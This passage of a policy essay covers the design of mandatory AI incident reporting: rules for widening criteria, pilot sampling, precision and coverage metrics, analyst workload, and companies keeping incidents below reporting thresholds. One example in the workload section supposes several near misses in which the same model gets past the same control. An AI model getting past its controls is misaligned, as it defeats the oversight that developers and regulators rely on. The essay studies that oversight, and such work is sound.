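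With **capacity-linked expansion**, the law requires new kinds of report once the agency meets a target, such as sorting 95% of existing reports within three working days. This protects the agency from overload, but whoever sets its budget can prevent the expansion by refusing to pay for staff. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed a similar weakness in a proposal for federal tests of new models. A developer could release a model if the evaluator missed its deadline, so the test would bind developers only if the evaluator had enough staff. A final date would help. For example, the quarterly summaries could start after two years even if the agency had missed its target.

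A pilot can show how many reports to expect. Suppose eight developers log their near misses for a year. The agency then picks six weeks at random and asks for every entry from those weeks. If it receives 69, it can expect about 600 a year. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 460 to 740, and the range would be wider if near misses come in clusters. Because the agency picks the weeks afterwards, developers can't be more careful, or log fewer near misses, only in the weeks it will check. If the pilot is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to decline.

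An **expiry date** forces legislators to decide whether to keep a reporting mandate. Gailmard and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, which end a mandate on a set date unless legislators renew it. But if legislators can't agree, the whole mandate ends, so anyone who can block a bill can end the reporting.

A legislature could put the expiry date on the *exemption* instead. The law might exempt near misses until January 2029 and require summaries of them from then on. Opponents would then have to pass a bill to keep the criteria narrow, rather than just block a bill to widen them. This is the strongest of the five protections against a starter list that never grows. But it commits the state to wider criteria before anyone knows whether they will work, so the agency needs a way to test them before they take effect.

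### What to measure

Four measurements would tell the agency most of what it needs to know.

**Precision** is the share of reports that concern events the agency needed to know about. Analysts can estimate it by judging a random sample of reports, and they should calculate it separately for each trigger. In the invented industry, 80 of the 179 immediate reports concerned serious events, so precision was 45%. If the agency also collected 600 near misses and 60 of them proved important, overall precision would fall to 18%. That would look like a failure, even though the agency would have learned about 60 more important events and the immediate reports would be as good as before.

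The agency needs an independent list of events to estimate coverage, the share of events that get reported, because it can't calculate this from its own files. An estimated 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, a figure that could be calculated partly because at least ten other systems supplied reports in addition to the main one. For AI, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests checking companies' reports against third-party databases. If such a database listed 40 serious events and the agency had reports of 30 of them, estimated coverage would be 75%. The true figure would probably be lower, because these databases rely heavily on news stories, and a company is more likely to report an event that the press already knows about. Audits of companies' logs would find some of the events that the databases miss.

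**Time to triage** is the time between when a report arrives and when the agency makes its first decision about it. The agency should track the slowest tenth of reports as well as the median, because the median could be one day even if a few dozen reports have waited for months.

The agency can track the share of reports that lead to a warning, an investigation or a repair. It could inflate this figure by sending a routine letter about every report, so an outsider should check a sample. Some reports matter only in combination, so if ten minor reports lead to one useful warning, all ten should count.

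The summaries should include the amount of use alongside these figures, because more reports may reflect more use. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such base rates first among the unresolved problems with their own proposal.

Publishing the four measurements would let outsiders judge whether the criteria work. One of the six tests in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is whether a government has published official records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents. California keeps individual reports closed to the public, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators' copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. A table of each trigger's precision and triage time would not reveal such secrets.

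### Five analysts and 600 near misses

Suppose the agency with five analysts has run the narrow regime for a year. It has 7,500 staff hours and spends 716 of them reading immediate reports. Based on the pilot, it expects quarterly summaries to contain about 600 near misses with high potential severity. Reading these at four hours each would take 2,400 hours, bringing the total to 3,116 hours, or 42% of the analysts' time.

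That leaves plenty of room, but it doesn't include follow-up. The 80 serious events in the immediate reports already need 40 hours of investigation each. Suppose 60 of the near misses also deserve investigation.

| Work | Total hours | Share of five analysts' time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading immediate reports | 716 | 10% |
| Also reading 600 near misses | 3,116 | 42% |
| Also investigating 80 serious events | 6,316 | 84% |
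| Also investigating 60 near misses separately | 8,716 | 116% |
| Investigating the 60 near misses as 12 groups instead | 6,796 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the 60 near misses come from 12 underlying faults, each taking 40 hours to investigate. For example, several near misses may involve the same model getting past the same control. Grouping them brings the load below 100%, to 91%, but that leaves little room for a burst of reports after a flaw in a popular model. The agency should therefore hire a sixth analyst, which would reduce the load to 76%, and start collecting the summaries.

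A general rule could work the same way. The agency would add a new kind of report when:

1. it has sorted existing reports on time for two quarters in a row
2. the expected load, including follow-up, is below 80%
3. at least one in ten of the new reports in a pilot told it something important that it had not already learned elsewhere.

No study has established these cut-offs, so an agency would have to adjust them. If a harm could kill thousands, the agency might be justified in collecting reports even if only one in 100 was useful. If the agency failed the first or second test, it could begin with a random sample of near misses instead of waiting.

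The rule deliberately excludes the number of immediate reports, because severe events are so rare that a year with few or no such reports is no reason to keep the criteria narrow.

The same measurements can justify narrowing the criteria again. If 300 reports of one kind of event have led to no action, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports would lead to action. It could then exempt that kind of event by name, as the NRC did with false activations of ventilation systems. It should still collect reports on a random tenth of the exempted events, in case a change in the technology makes them useful. A heavy load of reports is a weaker reason to narrow the criteria, because better sorting or more staff may solve the problem without losing information.

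### When the first phase becomes permanent

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early choices to shape how it manages AI risks for years. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks the norms taking shape now will be difficult to revise, and concludes that reporting rules should be precise from the start. If later changes are difficult, that is a good reason for precision, and also a reason to write the second phase into the first law.

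The first phase can also persist because the agency has no near-miss reports to justify the second. To prevent this, the law could require developers to log near misses from the first day, even if they don't yet have to report them. Banks offer a precedent. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II framework, a set of international banking standards, treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. The logs would also make the pilot and the audits possible.

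### Just below the line

Any reporting threshold gives companies a reason to classify an event as not reportable. Some American breach laws exempted encrypted data on the assumption that a thief couldn't read it. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari found that under these laws companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

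An agency can check companies' logs for signs that incidents are being kept below the reporting threshold. Suppose a law requires reports of incidents that cost more than $100,000, and incidents become steadily rarer as their cost rises. If the logs show 40 incidents that cost between $90,000 and $100,000 but only 12 between $100,000 and $110,000, companies are probably underestimating some costs. Auditors should then recalculate the costs of those 40 incidents. They should also look for single failures that a company has recorded as several smaller ones.

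Unclear definitions make the problem worse, because a company may honestly believe it has nothing to report. Herbosch suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't notify the EU about the RubyGems episode. He recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A telephone line like Britain's for data breaches would help companies that are unsure whether they must report, though a company that wants to avoid reporting has no reason to call.

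### When the definitions keep changing

Regularly updating the categories makes it harder to compare one year with the next, but categories that never change become useless. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification by technical method that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The agency can limit the damage to its trend data by changing definitions at most once a year and having analysts classify reports under both the old and new versions for the first year after each change. Suppose it received 200 reports in 2027, widened a definition, and received 320 in 2028. Total reports rose by 60%, but if only 190 of the 320 would have counted under the old definition, reports of comparable incidents fell by 5%.

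A well-designed form also makes a reporting regime easier to widen. Frase and Dixon recommend recording separate facts about each incident instead of assigning it to one category in a fixed hierarchy. If an agency records the harm, the cause, the type of system and the setting separately, it can add a new cause without affecting its figures on harm. CSET has proposed a standard set of these facts for mandatory reports, which voluntary and citizen reports could also use.

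Some information won't fit any category, so the form also needs space for free text. American banks' suspicious activity reports combine free text with categories that FinCEN updates as new kinds of crime appear. Frase and Dixon acknowledge that these reports are messier than the standard form for large cash transactions, but consider them much better at revealing new problems. If an AI agency later adds a category for a danger nobody recognised in 2027, it can search the old descriptions to find when that danger first appeared.
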